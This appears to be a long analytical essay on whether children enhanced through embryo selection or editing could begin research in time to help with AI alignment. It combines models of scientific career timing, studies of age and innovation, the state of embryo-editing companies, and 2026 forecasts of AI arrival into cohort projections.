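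The view also has an answer to the burden of knowledge. Jones treats training time as the breadth of what someone studies multiplied by the distance to the frontier, which leaves out how fast she learns. If her speed is s, her training time is:

E = b × D ÷ s

Suppose a typical future innovator starts studying her field seriously at 18 and is ready to make major discoveries at 31. Someone who learned twice as fast would be ready at 24 or 25. If she had also started at 12, she would be ready at 18 or 19. If AI has a steady 5% chance each year of becoming able to make such discoveries, being ready twelve years sooner nearly doubles her chance of being ready before AI is.

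Famous prodigies can't show how often very able people do important work early, because people remember them for being exceptional. Few of the laureates and inventors Jones studied had made their great achievement by 26. Many of the others must have been extremely able too, and they still took until their thirties or later. But few of them can have had a childhood designed to get them to the frontier of their field quickly, so their careers don't show how early they could have started.

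### Simonton's model of a career

The psychologist Dean Simonton's model of creative careers separates the effect of ability from the effect of starting early. He published it in *Psychological Review* in 1997, and Hambrick (1998) gives a detailed summary. A person begins her career with a stock of m workable ideas, which Simonton calls her initial creative potential. At any time, some of these ideas have not occurred to her yet, some are half-developed in her notebooks, and the rest are finished products such as papers. New ideas occur to her at a rate proportional to the number still left in the stock, and she finishes them at a rate proportional to the number in her notebooks. The two constants are a, the ideation rate, and b, the elaboration rate. Her yearly output after t years is then:

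p(t) = c(e^(−at) − e^(−bt)), where c = abm ÷ (b − a)

Output starts at zero because the notebooks are empty. It climbs as they fill, then falls as the stock of new ideas runs down. It is highest when:

t = ln(b ÷ a) ÷ (b − a)

The potential m does not appear in this second formula. Someone with four times the potential produces four times as much every year, but she peaks at the same point in her career.

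Simonton's values, which *Predicting publication productivity for researchers* (2019) reproduces, are a = 0.04, b = 0.05 and c = 61. They describe someone with a potential of 305 publications, whose output peaks at five a year about 22 years into her career. If she starts at 20, she peaks at 42, and at 80 she produces half as much as at her peak. This fits Simonton's summary of the evidence in *Does Creativity Decline with Age?*, where he writes that output peaks in the late thirties or early forties and that expected output at 80 is about half the maximum. He adds that a person's best single work tends to come at roughly the age when output is highest.

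In Simonton's model, a career starts when someone begins combining ideas in her field, perhaps as a student, which is earlier than Jones's onset age of 31. Adding 22 years to 31 would put the peak at 53, which neither of them found.

### How much time extra ability saves

Early in a career, total output is roughly abmt² ÷ 2, so the wait for a first finished product is about:

√(2 ÷ abm) years

Raising a person's potential, m, from 100 to 400 shortens the time before her first product from about 3.2 years to 1.6, but she doesn't peak any earlier.

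Simonton assumes that the share of a person's products that are major stays the same throughout her career, which he calls the equal-odds rule. Somebody who produces more each year has more chances, so her first major work should come sooner. The table gives the age at which, under the model, a person could expect to have produced one major work if one product in twenty is major, a figure chosen only for illustration.

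| Potential | Age at start | First product | First major work | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 23 | 38 | 42 |
| 400 | 20 | 22 | 28 | 42 |
| 100 | 14 | 17 | 32 | 36 |
| 400 | 14 | 16 | 22 | 36 |

Starting six years earlier brings a researcher's whole career, including their best years, forward by six years. Quadrupling their potential brings their first major work forward by ten years but doesn't make their best years come sooner. Greater ability could therefore save more time than an early start if one breakthrough would be enough.

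A fourfold difference in potential is not extreme among existing scientists. Hambrick reports that in most fields the top tenth of contributors produce about half of everything and the bottom half produce only 15%, so the average member of the top tenth is nearly 17 times as productive as the average member of the bottom half. But nobody has shown how many IQ points it would take to quadruple m. Simonton counts intelligence as a partly inherited influence on m, alongside upbringing, education and how richly a person's ideas connect with one another. A 10% increase in m would bring the first major work in the table's first row forward by about a year, and the first product by about two months.

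### How well the model holds up

Simonton's 1997 model predicts that people who produce more over a lifetime make their first contribution younger and their last one older, but peak at the same age as everybody else. He tested an earlier version of these ideas on 2,026 scientists and inventors and found support for all eight predictions, according to his own summary in *Abstracts 1-199*. One of his earlier reviews cites a study of psychologists in which eminence barely correlated with the age at which they did their most influential work.

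The link between high lifetime output and an early first contribution mildly supports the view that abler people start sooner. But output is not the same as ability, and the early start might explain the high output, because someone who starts at 19 has more years in which to publish.

Simonton's model can't show whether abler people do important work sooner, because he assumes that potential and starting age are unrelated. He reasons that they have different causes. Starting age depends on when a person began learning the field, which psychologists of expertise think takes about ten years, while potential depends on what the person's mind does with that knowledge. Even Mozart, who began composing at 5, needed ten years of practice before he wrote anything outstanding, according to the Psychonomic Society's *The early shining bird flies longer*. If greater ability doesn't shorten the ten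 years, an enhanced child could finish them sooner only by starting earlier.

Mozart is only one case, and he still produced outstanding work at about 15. People who learn much faster than others would probably also master a science sooner. If so, potential and starting age are related, contrary to the model's assumption. Jones's model makes a similar assumption, so neither tests the main claim of people who expect enhanced children to start early.

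Simonton also assumes that the rates at which scientists think of ideas (a) and finish them (b) depend on the field and not on the person. If both rates were 25% higher for enhanced researchers, their output would peak 18 years into their careers instead of 22, because they would use up their ideas sooner.

The curve describes averages, and many careers don't follow it. *Predicting publication productivity for researchers* suggests that it suits prolific scientists with long careers but not some others. Sunahara, Perc and Ribeiro (2023), in *Universal productivity patterns in research careers*, sorted the careers of almost 8,500 scientists from more than fifty disciplines into six patterns. In almost three-quarters of the careers, output kept increasing or rose to a peak and then fell. The other patterns were constant, U-shaped, decreasing and roughly periodic. Peaks came much more often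 around mid-career than early.

### Whether the best paper comes at random

If the equal-odds rule is right, a scientist's age should not affect whether a particular paper is her best. In 2016, Roberta Sinatra and colleagues found that each of a scientist's papers, from first to last, was equally likely to become her most cited.

This rule is encouraging for anyone hoping for early results. Of a hundred scientists with fifty papers each, about ten would have their most cited paper among their first five. But they would still have to write those five, and the rule doesn't predict at what age they would do so. An 18-year-old with five serious papers must have learned her field by her mid-teens.

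Sinatra and colleagues explained their data with a model in which a paper's impact is:

c = Q × p

The term p is luck, which varies from paper to paper. The term Q belongs to the scientist and stays constant throughout her career. *Author Impact* (2020) gives the formula for estimating it:

Q = e^(⟨log c⟩ − μ)

Here ⟨log c⟩ is the average logarithm of the citations to the scientist's papers, and μ is the average logarithm of luck across everybody's papers. If one scientist's Q is twice another's, her papers get twice as many citations as the other's equally lucky papers. If Q measures ability, an abler scientist has her full advantage from her first paper. As in Simonton's model, her first paper above a given standard would tend to come sooner than other people's, but her best paper would not.

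Q may not measure ability, however. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) argues that an extended version of an older model could produce the same data without any differences in talent. In the older model, scientists cite a few random papers and copy some of their references, so papers that already have many citations pick up more, whatever their quality. If something like this explains Q, we can infer little from it about what cleverer scientists would achieve.

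### The most innovative paper

Li, Livan and Righi (2023), in *Quantifying the Dynamics of Peak Innovation in Scientific Careers*, looked at innovation instead of citations and found a different pattern. They followed 27,641 computer scientists and 34,527 physicists whose careers began between 1980 and 2000 and lasted at least twenty years. They found each person's paper with the highest disruption score, which is high when later researchers cite a paper without citing the work it drew on. They shuffled each person's scores among that person's papers, keeping the publication dates the same, to see when the top score would have come by chance.

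In both fields, the real peak came earlier on average than the peak in the shuffled careers. A researcher's other papers from her peak year also scored higher than her earlier or later papers, so the peak seems to have been a good period and not just one lucky paper.

But part of this could be due to a decline in disruption scores across science, which Li and colleagues also found. A researcher's early papers appeared when scores were generally higher, so her top score would tend to come early even if age had no effect on her work. Shuffling the scores doesn't correct for the decline.

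Their other results give less reason to hurry. Researchers' peak years were more innovative when they followed a longer gap in publishing and when the researchers published fewer papers at the time. After adjusting for the general decline and other factors, Li and colleagues also found that peaks later in a career tended to be higher. These associations are weak, and the statistical models account for no more than 14% of the variation. Still, they fit poorly with the idea that more papers mean more chances of a breakthrough. A 17-year-old whose sponsors wanted publications every few months might do worse than one left alone for three years.

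### Novelty rises and disruption falls

The largest study of age and originality in science appeared in the journal *Science* in May 2026. Haochuan Cui and colleagues used data on 12.5 million scientists who had published at least three papers between 1960 and 2020, according to *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age* (Steimer, 2026). They measured two kinds of originality, novelty and disruption. A paper is novel if it draws on areas of research that people had not connected before. Cui and colleagues treat disruption, the measure Li and colleagues used, as a sign that a paper's ideas have replaced older ones. As scientists' academic age rose, their papers became more novel and less disruptive.

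One possible reason is that people stay attached to what they learned first. The average age of the papers a scientist cites rises by about a month with each year of her career, according to Pittwire, the University of Pittsburgh's news site. The paper she cites most often typically came out two years before her own first publication.

If this is right, when an enhanced cohort would be most useful depends on what alignment research needs. If the present approach is wrong and needs replacing, the cohort might do its most important work soon after it starts publishing. If the solution lies in connecting existing ideas from separate fields, the cohort might be more useful in its later years.

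### Criticism of the disruption index

Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, reject the measure behind half of this finding. The index is:

D = (i − j) ÷ (i + j + k)

Here i is the number of later papers that cite the paper but not its references, j is the number that cite both, and k is the number that cite only its references. If only three papers have ever cited it, two without its references and one with them, it scores 0.33 and counts as disruptive.

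Larrègue and Gingras recalculated the figures for countries from Cui and colleagues' data. Iraq came first, with a positive score for 57.5% of its papers, and Nigeria second, with 56%. India came 26th with 34.3%, and China 66th with 26.9%. The average academic age in Iraq, Nigeria and China is almost the same, between 5.2 and 5.5 years, so the youth of Iraqi scientists can't explain why their share is twice China's. Larrègue and Gingras suggest that high scores may partly reflect small or poorly funded research systems, or authors who cite local work instead of international work. They conclude that the data show only that younger researchers cite differently, and that nobody knows what the difference means.

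Their objection is very strong against the country rankings but somewhat weaker against the finding on age, which compares scientists at different stages of their careers and also appears within each of seven broad fields. About a quarter of early-career researchers wrote a paper in the most disruptive tenth of papers, and this became much less common as they got older. Something does seem to change as scientists age, but an index that puts Iraq far ahead of China can't show that they lose the ability to make breakthroughs.

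Fang and Evans (2025), in *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science*, offer another explanation of what the disruption index measures. James Evans is also one of Cui's co-authors. They found that in about 74% of the citations that count as disruptive, the later paper cites neither the work's references nor any other papers that cite the work. Researchers often cite tools and methods in this way. For example, the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, briefly cites layer normalization, a technique it uses as a component. Fang and Evans's own "foundation" index is high when later papers cite a work together with others that build on it, and it identifies Nobel Prize-winning papers better than the disruption index does. The fall in disruption with age could therefore partly mean that older scientists produce fewer tools for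 other researchers to use.

### Scientists who change fields

The decline is also slower for some people than for others. Lin, Risha and colleagues (2026), in *The Longevity of Innovation*, measured how readily scientists move between fields. They found that the number of fields a person has worked in, F, grows with the number of papers she has written, N, roughly as:

F ~ N^β

The physicist Giovanni Abbiendi has a β of 0.23. Herbert Simon, who worked in psychology, economics, computer science and philosophy, has a β of 0.72. With those values, going from one paper to a hundred multiplies the number of fields by about 3 for Abbiendi and about 28 for Simon.

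Lin and colleagues then compared 87,419 scientists whose careers had lasted at least forty years. Disruption fell with academic age in every group. But the quarter with the highest β were more disruptive at every stage than the quarter with the lowest β, the specialists. Late in their careers, the highest-β scientists were about as disruptive as the specialists had been at the start. They also published considerably fewer papers each year. The study uses the disruption index, so Larrègue and Gingras's criticism applies to it too.

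If the finding holds, an enhanced child who learned a narrower subject to start research early might publish at 18 but be less original throughout her career than if she had learned more widely. She might avoid this by changing fields later, although people who change fields may be more original to begin with.

### Why academic age cannot give the lag

Two scientists with an academic age of five might be 24 and 39, if one first published at 19 and the other at 34. The age at which enhanced children would first publish is unknown, and people who expect them to start early hope to lower it.

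The effect of starting early also depends on whether the changes come from years spent in a field or from age. If scientists become less disruptive because they have grown attached to the ideas they started with, someone who began at 15 would have her most disruptive years in her late teens. If good research also needs a maturity that people reach only in their twenties, starting at 15 would use up some of those years before she was mature enough to make the most of them.

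Simonton thinks how long someone has been in their career matters more than their age. People who start late also peak late, often at ages when early starters are past their best, which would be hard to explain if ageing brains caused the decline. *A Minimal Theory of Creative Ability* attributes the rise in achievement early in a career to growing expertise, which depends on time spent in the field.

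However, late starters are a poor guide to very early ones. Someone who takes up chemistry at 40 and peaks at 62 has an adult's brain and experience from the beginning. It doesn't follow that a child who took it up at 10 would peak at 32. Too few children have begun serious research for anyone to know.

A first publication can also be a misleading starting point for measuring academic age. A 16-year-old who spends a summer in a laboratory may be one of twelve authors on a paper. Her academic age starts with that paper, even if she does no more research until she is 23.

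### When mental abilities peak

Different mental abilities peak at very different ages. Joshua Hartshorne and Laura Germine, who tested tens of thousands of people, found in 2015 that people process information fastest at about 18 or 19. Short-term memory improves until about 25 and starts to decline at about 35. Vocabulary, a common measure of accumulated knowledge, keeps growing until people are in their sixties or older.

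Reasoning about unfamiliar problems, which is closest to what people usually mean by intelligence, generally peaks in early adulthood. Judgement seems to mature much later. In 2025 Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski combined measures of reasoning, knowledge, personality and judgement into a single index, which peaked between ages 55 and 60. The result depends on how much weight each measure gets, and the index wasn't designed to predict scientific discoveries. Such comparisons also mostly test people of different ages at the same time, so some of the differences may be due to generation rather than age.

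Creativity tests don't clearly favour the young either. *Older adults can outperform younger adults in creative problem solving* reports an experiment in which about 245 people had ten minutes to suggest ways to protect an egg. Young, middle-aged and older adults came up with similar numbers of ideas. The older adults had an average of 3.3 ideas that went beyond the obvious approaches, compared with 2.8 across all participants. The task is very different from scientific research, but the result suggests that people don't simply run out of original ideas as they age.

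Reasoning ability peaks at about 20, but scientists do their best work closer to 40, presumably because research also takes knowledge and judgement. An enhanced 18-year-old might reason better than any of her colleagues but be worse at telling which problems are worth five years of work. That would be a serious handicap in alignment research if Benson-Tilsen is right that it depends especially on judgement.

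### What a few IQ points could change

The IQ gains that parents can buy now would probably change these ages very little. Psychologists once calculated IQ by dividing a child's mental age by her actual age and multiplying by 100, which allows a rough estimate of the effect. By that definition, a 14-year-old with an IQ of 107 reasons like an average 15-year-old, so the 7 points that Nucleus advertises would put her about a year ahead. She might finish school a year early, if her school allowed it.

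A small gain could affect the earliest researcher in a cohort more than the typical one. It would roughly quadruple the number of people with an IQ above 145, and the quickest member of a large group tends to be quicker than the quickest member of a small one. On Jones's curve for 2000, the first of 25 future great innovators would become active at about 24, and the first of 100 at about 21. But he has little data on such young ages. The cohort would also have to be huge to include that many great innovators, because only a tiny fraction of people with an IQ above 145 become one.

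Much larger gains in intelligence might lower these ages. IQ was originally defined as mental age divided by actual age, times 100. By that definition, a ten-year-old with an IQ of 175, the average Benson-Tilsen hopes for, would reason like a 17- or 18-year-old. She could start a university course before her teens, although she would still need time to learn the subject. Modern tests define IQ by how rare a score is, so this comparison is very rough for scores this high.

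Past careers are a poor guide to children like her. A standard bell curve implies that a little over 2,000 people alive today have an IQ of 175 or more, and most of them never had an education planned around it. The career studies also didn't measure their scientists' intelligence. They compared people by prizes, publications and citations, which all depend on luck and opportunity as well as ability.

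## When each group of enhanced children would reach research age

The first children born from edited embryos are now about eight years old, and the first child known to have been born after polygenic screening is six. None of them was edited or selected for intelligence. Children whose parents selected embryos for predicted intelligence are younger, and there are probably few of them.

### The births so far

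In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited. He tried to make them immune to HIV by disabling CCR5, a gene for a protein the virus uses to enter cells. According to Mother Jones (2026), nobody has independently confirmed that this worked, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. *How to Make Superbabies* reports that a third child was born from the same experiment and that all three were healthy six years later. The births show that an edited embryo can become a living child, but not that editing can raise intelligence.

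The first known baby from polygenic screening, a girl named Aurea, was born in May 2020, according to an article republished by the Center for Genetics and Society. Her parents had four embryos and picked the one with the best predicted odds of avoiding heart disease, diabetes and cancer, Bloomberg's *Picking Embryos With Best Health Odds Sparks New DNA Debate* reported in 2021.

The birth date of the first child chosen for predicted intelligence is less certain. In 2021, Bloomberg found no company offering to score embryos for educational attainment, a trait closely related to intelligence. Genomic Prediction, which had screened Aurea's embryo, had offered to warn parents of likely intellectual disability but stopped after talk of eugenics in the media. *How to Make Superbabies* says that Heliospect was the first company to sell selection for enhancement, starting quietly in about early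 2023. A couple who used it immediately could have had a baby by the end of that year. A competitor, Herasight, was founded in 2023 and made its service public in 2025, according to SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease*. Unless some parents had the analysis done privately before Heliospect began selling it, the oldest of these children are about three.

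Probably few children have been born from embryos chosen for IQ, because the service is expensive. Heliospect charged $50,000 to test 100 embryos and claimed a gain of six IQ points (Basile, 2024, *Increase a baby’s IQ 6+ points by… testing the embryo?*). Herasight's standard service also costs about $50,000, and a commenter on the LessWrong post *The Practical Guide to Superbabies* says the cheaper version leaves out IQ. Nucleus charges a few thousand dollars and has analysed thousands of embryos, but clinics implant only some of those they test, and not all parents choose by IQ.

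The companies' claims about intelligence will be hard to check for years. Individual scores vary so much that reliably detecting a six-point gain would take about a hundred selected children and a hundred similar unselected children. A three-point gain would take about four hundred of each. The children would also have to be old enough for an IQ test to predict their adult ability reasonably well, and the oldest will reach that age in the 2030s.

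### Three cohorts and their ages

The table shows when children born in three years would reach the key ages in Jones's data on Nobel laureates and great inventors. Aurea belongs to the first cohort. Most children from embryos that parents are choosing now will belong to the second. The third represents children who might be born using a stronger method, if one exists by then.

| Age | Born 2020 | Born 2027 | Born 2035 |
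|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 2035 | 2042 | 2050 |
| 19, the youngest age in Jones's data | 2039 | 2046 | 2054 |
| 26, by which 7% had made their great achievement | 2046 | 2053 | 2061 |
| 31, the onset age in 2000 | 2051 | 2058 | 2066 |
| 40, close to the peak age | 2060 | 2067 | 2075 |
| Onset, if it falls back to 23 | 2043 | 2050 | 2058 |
| Onset, if it keeps rising | 2055 | 2063 | 2072 |

A child born in 2027 who matched the youngest person in Jones's data would make a great discovery in 2046. If she followed the typical pattern, she would become active in research in 2058 and be most productive in the mid-2060s.

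The last row assumes that the onset age keeps rising at the twentieth-century rate of about 0.08 years per year. It isn't enough to add 27 years' worth of that rise to 31, because the onset age would go on rising while the child grew up. If a is the age at which she starts, she starts in the year 2027 + a, so:

a = 31 + 0.08 × (2027 + a − 2000)

a = 33.16 + 0.08a

a = 33.16 ÷ 0.92 ≈ 36

She would start in 2063, five years later than if the onset age had stopped rising in 2000. Under this assumption, a child born a year later would start about 13 months later.

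This projection extends a trend from the last century more than sixty years beyond the data, and the trend is uncertain. At the slower rate that Jones found for innovators of all nationalities, 0.053 years per year, the same child would start at about 34, in 2061. The comparison of medicine laureates described earlier suggests that the rise may have stopped.

A child born in 2027 would start research in 2050 if the onset age fell back to 23, as it was in 1900. That could happen if her field were so new that there was little to learn, or if she learned much faster than other people. Her earliest and latest start dates are 13 years apart, while the second and third cohorts are born eight years apart, in 2027 and 2035. The length of training may therefore matter more than which of those years a child is born in.

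### How much of their work would come by 2050, 2060 and 2070

The onset age is an average, so some members of a cohort would start earlier. Members of the cohort would do most of their work well after they started. With Jones's curves, one can estimate the share of its lifetime major work that a cohort would have done by a given year.

As before, multiplying the share of future innovators who are active by age a, L₁(a), by the potential they still have, L₂(a), gives the cohort's potential, x(a). For a cohort born in year B, the share of its work done by year Y is:

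share = sum of x(a) from age 15 to age Y − B ÷ sum of x(a) from age 15 to age 80

The estimates below use the version of the curves that Jones fitted to the ages of American scientists and engineers, which he also used for his own graph of how potential changed over the century. In that version:

- the onset age was 23.4 in 1900 and rose by 8.32 years over the century, to 31.7 in 2000
- the spread of starting ages, ω, is 2.38
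- potential falls to half at age 50.0, and the parameter for how gradual the decline is, ρ, is 9.12

The 2027 cohort, for example, will be 33 in 2060. L₁ is then 0.63, because 63% of the future innovators will have started, and L₂ is 0.87, so x is about 0.55. The sum of x over every age through 33 is equivalent to 2.1 years of work by a fully active cohort at full potential. The sum through age 80 is 19.2 years. By 2060 the cohort will have done 2.1 ÷ 19.2, or about 11%, of its lifetime major work.

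| Cohort | Onset age | By 2050 | By 2060 | By 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Born 2020 | As in 2000 | 5% | 36% | 69% |
| Born 2027 | As in 2000 | 0.3% | 11% | 47% |
| Born 2035 | As in 2000 | Under 0.1% | 0.7% | 17% |
| Born 2027 | Keeps rising | 0.1% | 3% | 32% |
| Born 2027 | Back to 23.4 | 5% | 33% | 62% |

If the children's careers are like those of past innovators, the 2027 cohort will do almost none of its life's work before 2050, more than a third in the 2060s, and half by about 2071.

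The percentages understate how much an early start would help, because people who start earlier also do more over their lifetimes. If the onset age returned to 23.4, the 2027 cohort would do about four times as much work by 2060 as it would with the onset age at its 2000 level, and about twenty times as much as it would if the onset age kept rising.

The figures for 2050 are much less certain than some of the others because they depend on how many people start before about 25, and Jones had few cases that young. With his curves for the whole American population, in which potential declines sooner, the 2027 cohort's figures are 14% by 2060 and 58% by 2070, instead of 11% and 47%. The calculation also leaves out deaths before 80 and assumes that people's research will be as useful in 2070 as it was in 2000.

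### Why the first cohorts matter least

These are shares of each cohort's own work. The first cohorts would probably do little that other people wouldn't have done. About 96,000 babies were born after IVF in the United States in 2023, according to Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026). If the parents of one in a hundred had selected for intelligence, there would be about 1,000 such children a year.

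*How to Make Superbabies* puts the gain from Heliospect's service at 3 to 7 IQ points. If the 1,000 children would have averaged 100 without selection, then on a standard bell curve a 3-point gain would add about one person with an IQ above 145, and a 7-point gain would add about four. If those four became scientists and worked on the right problem, they would have done about a tenth of their life's major work by 2060.

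Parents who can spend $50,000 on testing may well have children who would score above average anyway. If the children would have averaged 115, a 7-point gain adds about 40 people above 145, but still only about four above 160. That would make little difference if alignment research needs the kind of people Benson-Tilsen hopes for.

*How to Make Superbabies* estimates that 500 edits to one embryo would add about 50 IQ points, compared with about 12 from choosing the best of 500 embryos. If 1,000 children who would otherwise have averaged 100 gained 50 points, about 630 would have IQs above 145. The increase in the number of children above 145 would be roughly 150 times the increase from a 7-point gain.

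The 50-point figure is calculated from existing genetic data, and nobody has made 500 edits in a human embryo. The same post recommends caution with the first generation, because little is known about the side effects of going far beyond what occurs naturally. The first edited children might therefore gain less than the technique allowed. There might also be very few of them, since most parents would presumably want to see how other people's children turned out first.

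### Where embryo editing stands in late 2026

Bootstrap Bio, the company most openly interested in editing embryos for intelligence, has closed. It had asked on its website why "only the smart" should have access to smart genes. Its co-founder Chase Denecke told Mother Jones that it closed because it ran out of funding.

The others say they want to prevent disease. Preventive, which launched in 2025 with $30 million, says it will find out whether editing can safely correct devastating genetic conditions. Manhattan Genomics shut down in March 2026 after what its co-founder Cathy Tie called a "co-founder conflict", according to Undark. Tie then started Origin Genomics, which said at launch that it would work only on severe inherited diseases and only in the United States.

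Some people doubt that the companies will stop at disease. Mother Jones quotes the Berkeley gene-editing scientist Fyodor Urnov, who thinks "their sole purpose is 'baby improvement.'" Max Berry, a co-founder of the company Nucleostream, expressed a similar view at a meeting in Berkeley in 2025, but he approved of that purpose. He argued that editing has little medical use because parents can nearly always avoid a serious genetic disease by choosing an unaffected embryo. An analysis cited by Undark supports him that exceptions are rare. It estimated that, for 19 single-gene disorders, fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States are to couples who would almost certainly pass the disorder on to every embryo.

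A company that could prevent one of these diseases would not yet be able to raise intelligence. The simplest way to edit an embryo is to inject the editing molecules around the time of fertilisation. *How to Make Superbabies* estimates that this allows perhaps five edits in the first day, before the cell divides. Later edits may reach some cells and not others, and a clinic can't detect this reliably because it can safely remove only a few cells for testing. Five edits could prevent some diseases but would have almost no effect on intelligence, which depends on thousands of variants.

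Hundreds of edits would require a different approach. A laboratory would edit stem cells in a dish, check them, discard the damaged ones and repeat until it had made all the changes. It would then turn one of the cells into an embryo. However, human stem cells normally lose the ability to form a whole organism when grown in a dish. In December 2023 the biologist Sergiy Velychko and his colleagues published a way to make stem cells that may keep this ability. *How to Make Superbabies* treats the technique as a breakthrough, but one that still has to be shown to work as well in primates as the early data suggest.

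Editing has become more precise. In 2026 researchers at Columbia University reported using base editing, which changes single letters of DNA without cutting through both strands, on two genes in human embryos. According to the Center for Genetics and Society, Nathan Treff, a co-author who works for Nucleus, considers the study's biggest success to be that the embryos were not left with missing or extra chromosomes. But the researchers call clinical use "premature", and an outside expert told Scientific American that the work does not show that the editing is safe across the whole genome.

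The law is another obstacle. For about a decade, the United States Congress has used a clause in its annual spending bills to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials of edited embryos. A company could go abroad, and Preventive has reportedly considered the United Arab Emirates. But the Broad Institute, which licenses the two most precise editing methods, told Undark that its licences forbid using them to make inherited changes in people. A company might therefore need to develop its own tools, or work somewhere the institute's patents don't apply.

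### When a stronger method might arrive

Nobody knows when a method that adds tens of IQ points will be ready, so it is best to treat the date as an input. Allowing a year for the first pregnancies, and using the onset and peak ages of 2000:

start of major work ≈ year the method is ready + 32

peak ≈ year the method is ready + 41

The optimistic estimate comes from GeneSmith, who gave even odds of a working method within three to five years, or between 2029 and 2031 counting from the end of 2026. He assumed the current level of effort, and thought a global programme could do it in a couple of years. If the method were ready in 2031, the first children would begin major work in about 2063 and peak in about 2072.

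A cautious estimate can start from a May 2025 editorial, cited by Undark, by the leaders of three professional societies for gene and cell therapy. They expected the research needed to understand the risks of inherited edits to "take much more than a decade" by itself. If that means twenty years, the method is ready in 2045, the first children are born in 2046, and they begin major work in about 2077. The editorial is about safety in general, and a method that makes hundreds of edits might need longer.

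The Undark article also gives two earlier dates, but for easier goals. Berry thought that with enough money he could implant edited embryos abroad within 12 to 24 months. Paula Amato, a fertility specialist who now advises Preventive, said in June 2025 that editing was three to five years from clinical use. Amato is mainly interested in preventing serious disease. Berry did want smarter babies, but implanting an edited embryo is much easier than making the hundreds of edits that a large gain in intelligence would need. Either prediction could therefore be right without any child being born with a much higher IQ.

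Strongly enhanced children could contribute more than the enhanced children born now, even if they start later. Suppose that 1,000 children born in 2027 gain 7 IQ points from selection, and 1,000 born in 2035 gain 50 from editing. One measure of each cohort's contribution is the number of additional people above 145, multiplied by the share of their life's work they have done. By 2060 the edited cohort has done 0.7% of its work and the selected cohort 11%, but the edited cohort has contributed about nine times as much. If the edited children are born in 2045 instead, they have contributed about twice as much as the selected cohort by 2070. These ratios depend on how many people begin research in their early twenties, which is hard to tell from Jones's data, and on the assumption that everyone above 145 is equally able.

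On the same assumptions, the 2027 cohort would still be ahead in 2070 only if the edited children were born after about 2046, the date the cautious estimate gives.

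## How those dates compare with forecasts of AI

A child born in 2027 will be 15 in 2042 and 23 in 2050. If she has a typical career, she will become active in research in 2058, at 31, and be most productive around 2067. Forecasts from 2026 put the chance that AI will have overtaken her by 2058 at between about 25% and over 99%.

### What forecasters said in 2026

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit headed by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, forecasts the earliest dates. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development much. They mean roughly the point at which an AI company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to outperform top experts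 at virtually every task would arrive before 2028.

Their main reason was an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to. METR guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's own model had put the chance of such a large effect by November below 4%.

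The best source on how late AI might arrive is the group's August forecast, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). It concerns an easier milestone, an "automated coder" so good that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, and he was 90% sure it would happen by April 2030. Brendan Halstead's median was January 2029, but he gave a 10% chance that it would take until after January 2050. Eli Lifland's median was January 2030, but he gave a 10% chance that it would take until after October 2070.

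On Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, people predict when the first general AI system will be announced. In mid-2026 the median forecast was November 2030, with a 25% chance of a date after October 2036. To qualify, a single system has to pass several tests, including a long conversation with judges and assembling a model car, so a system could do excellent research for years before it qualified.

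*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives the slowest of the large 2026 forecasts, from a panel of AI experts surveyed between 20 April and 11 May. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

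The leaders of AI companies expect it much sooner. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) noted that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years, or by about April 2030. They raise money by making such predictions, and they rarely define the event as carefully as the panel did.

Surveys from before 2025 are now mainly of historical interest. In 2023, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). The answers depended heavily on the wording. When the question was about automating every occupation, the median answer was 2116, even though a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job.

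### The chance that each cohort is in time

The table shows the chance that each event has not happened by the end of the given year. The last two rows are checks that assume a constant yearly hazard from the end of 2026.

| Forecast | 2042 | 2050 | 2058 | 2067 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel, AGI | 75% | 60% | 49% | 39% |
| Online forecasters, general AI | 15% | 9% | 6% | 4% |
| Lifland, automated coder | 22% | 16% | 13% | 11% |
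| Halstead, automated coder | 14% | 10% | 7% | 5% |
| Kokotajlo, automated coder | Under 1% | Under 1% | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| Benson-Tilsen, AGI | 86% | 80% | 74% | 68% |
| 5% a year | 44% | 29% | 19% | 12% |
| 10% a year | 19% | 8% | 3% | 1% |

Most of these figures require some guesswork, because forecasters usually publish only two or three points. The panel's dates apply only if AGI arrives before 2100, so its 25%, 50% and 75% are multiplied by 0.8 to give 20%, 40% and 60%, with straight lines between those points. The figures for Metaculus and the automated coder are based on the assumption that the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve, which fits Metaculus's three published points well. If Metaculus's tail shrank at a constant rate instead, its figure for 2058 would be about 2%, not 6%. Benson-Tilsen's row converts his reported odds of about 20% by 2050 into a steady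 hazard of just under 1% a year.

For the three cohorts in the previous section, the chance of becoming active in research before the event is as follows.

| Born | Typical start | Expert panel | Metaculus | 5% a year | 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2051 | 59% | 8% | 28% | 7% |
| 2027 | 2058 | 49% | 6% | 19% | 3% |
| 2035 | 2066 | 39% | 4% | 13% | 1% |

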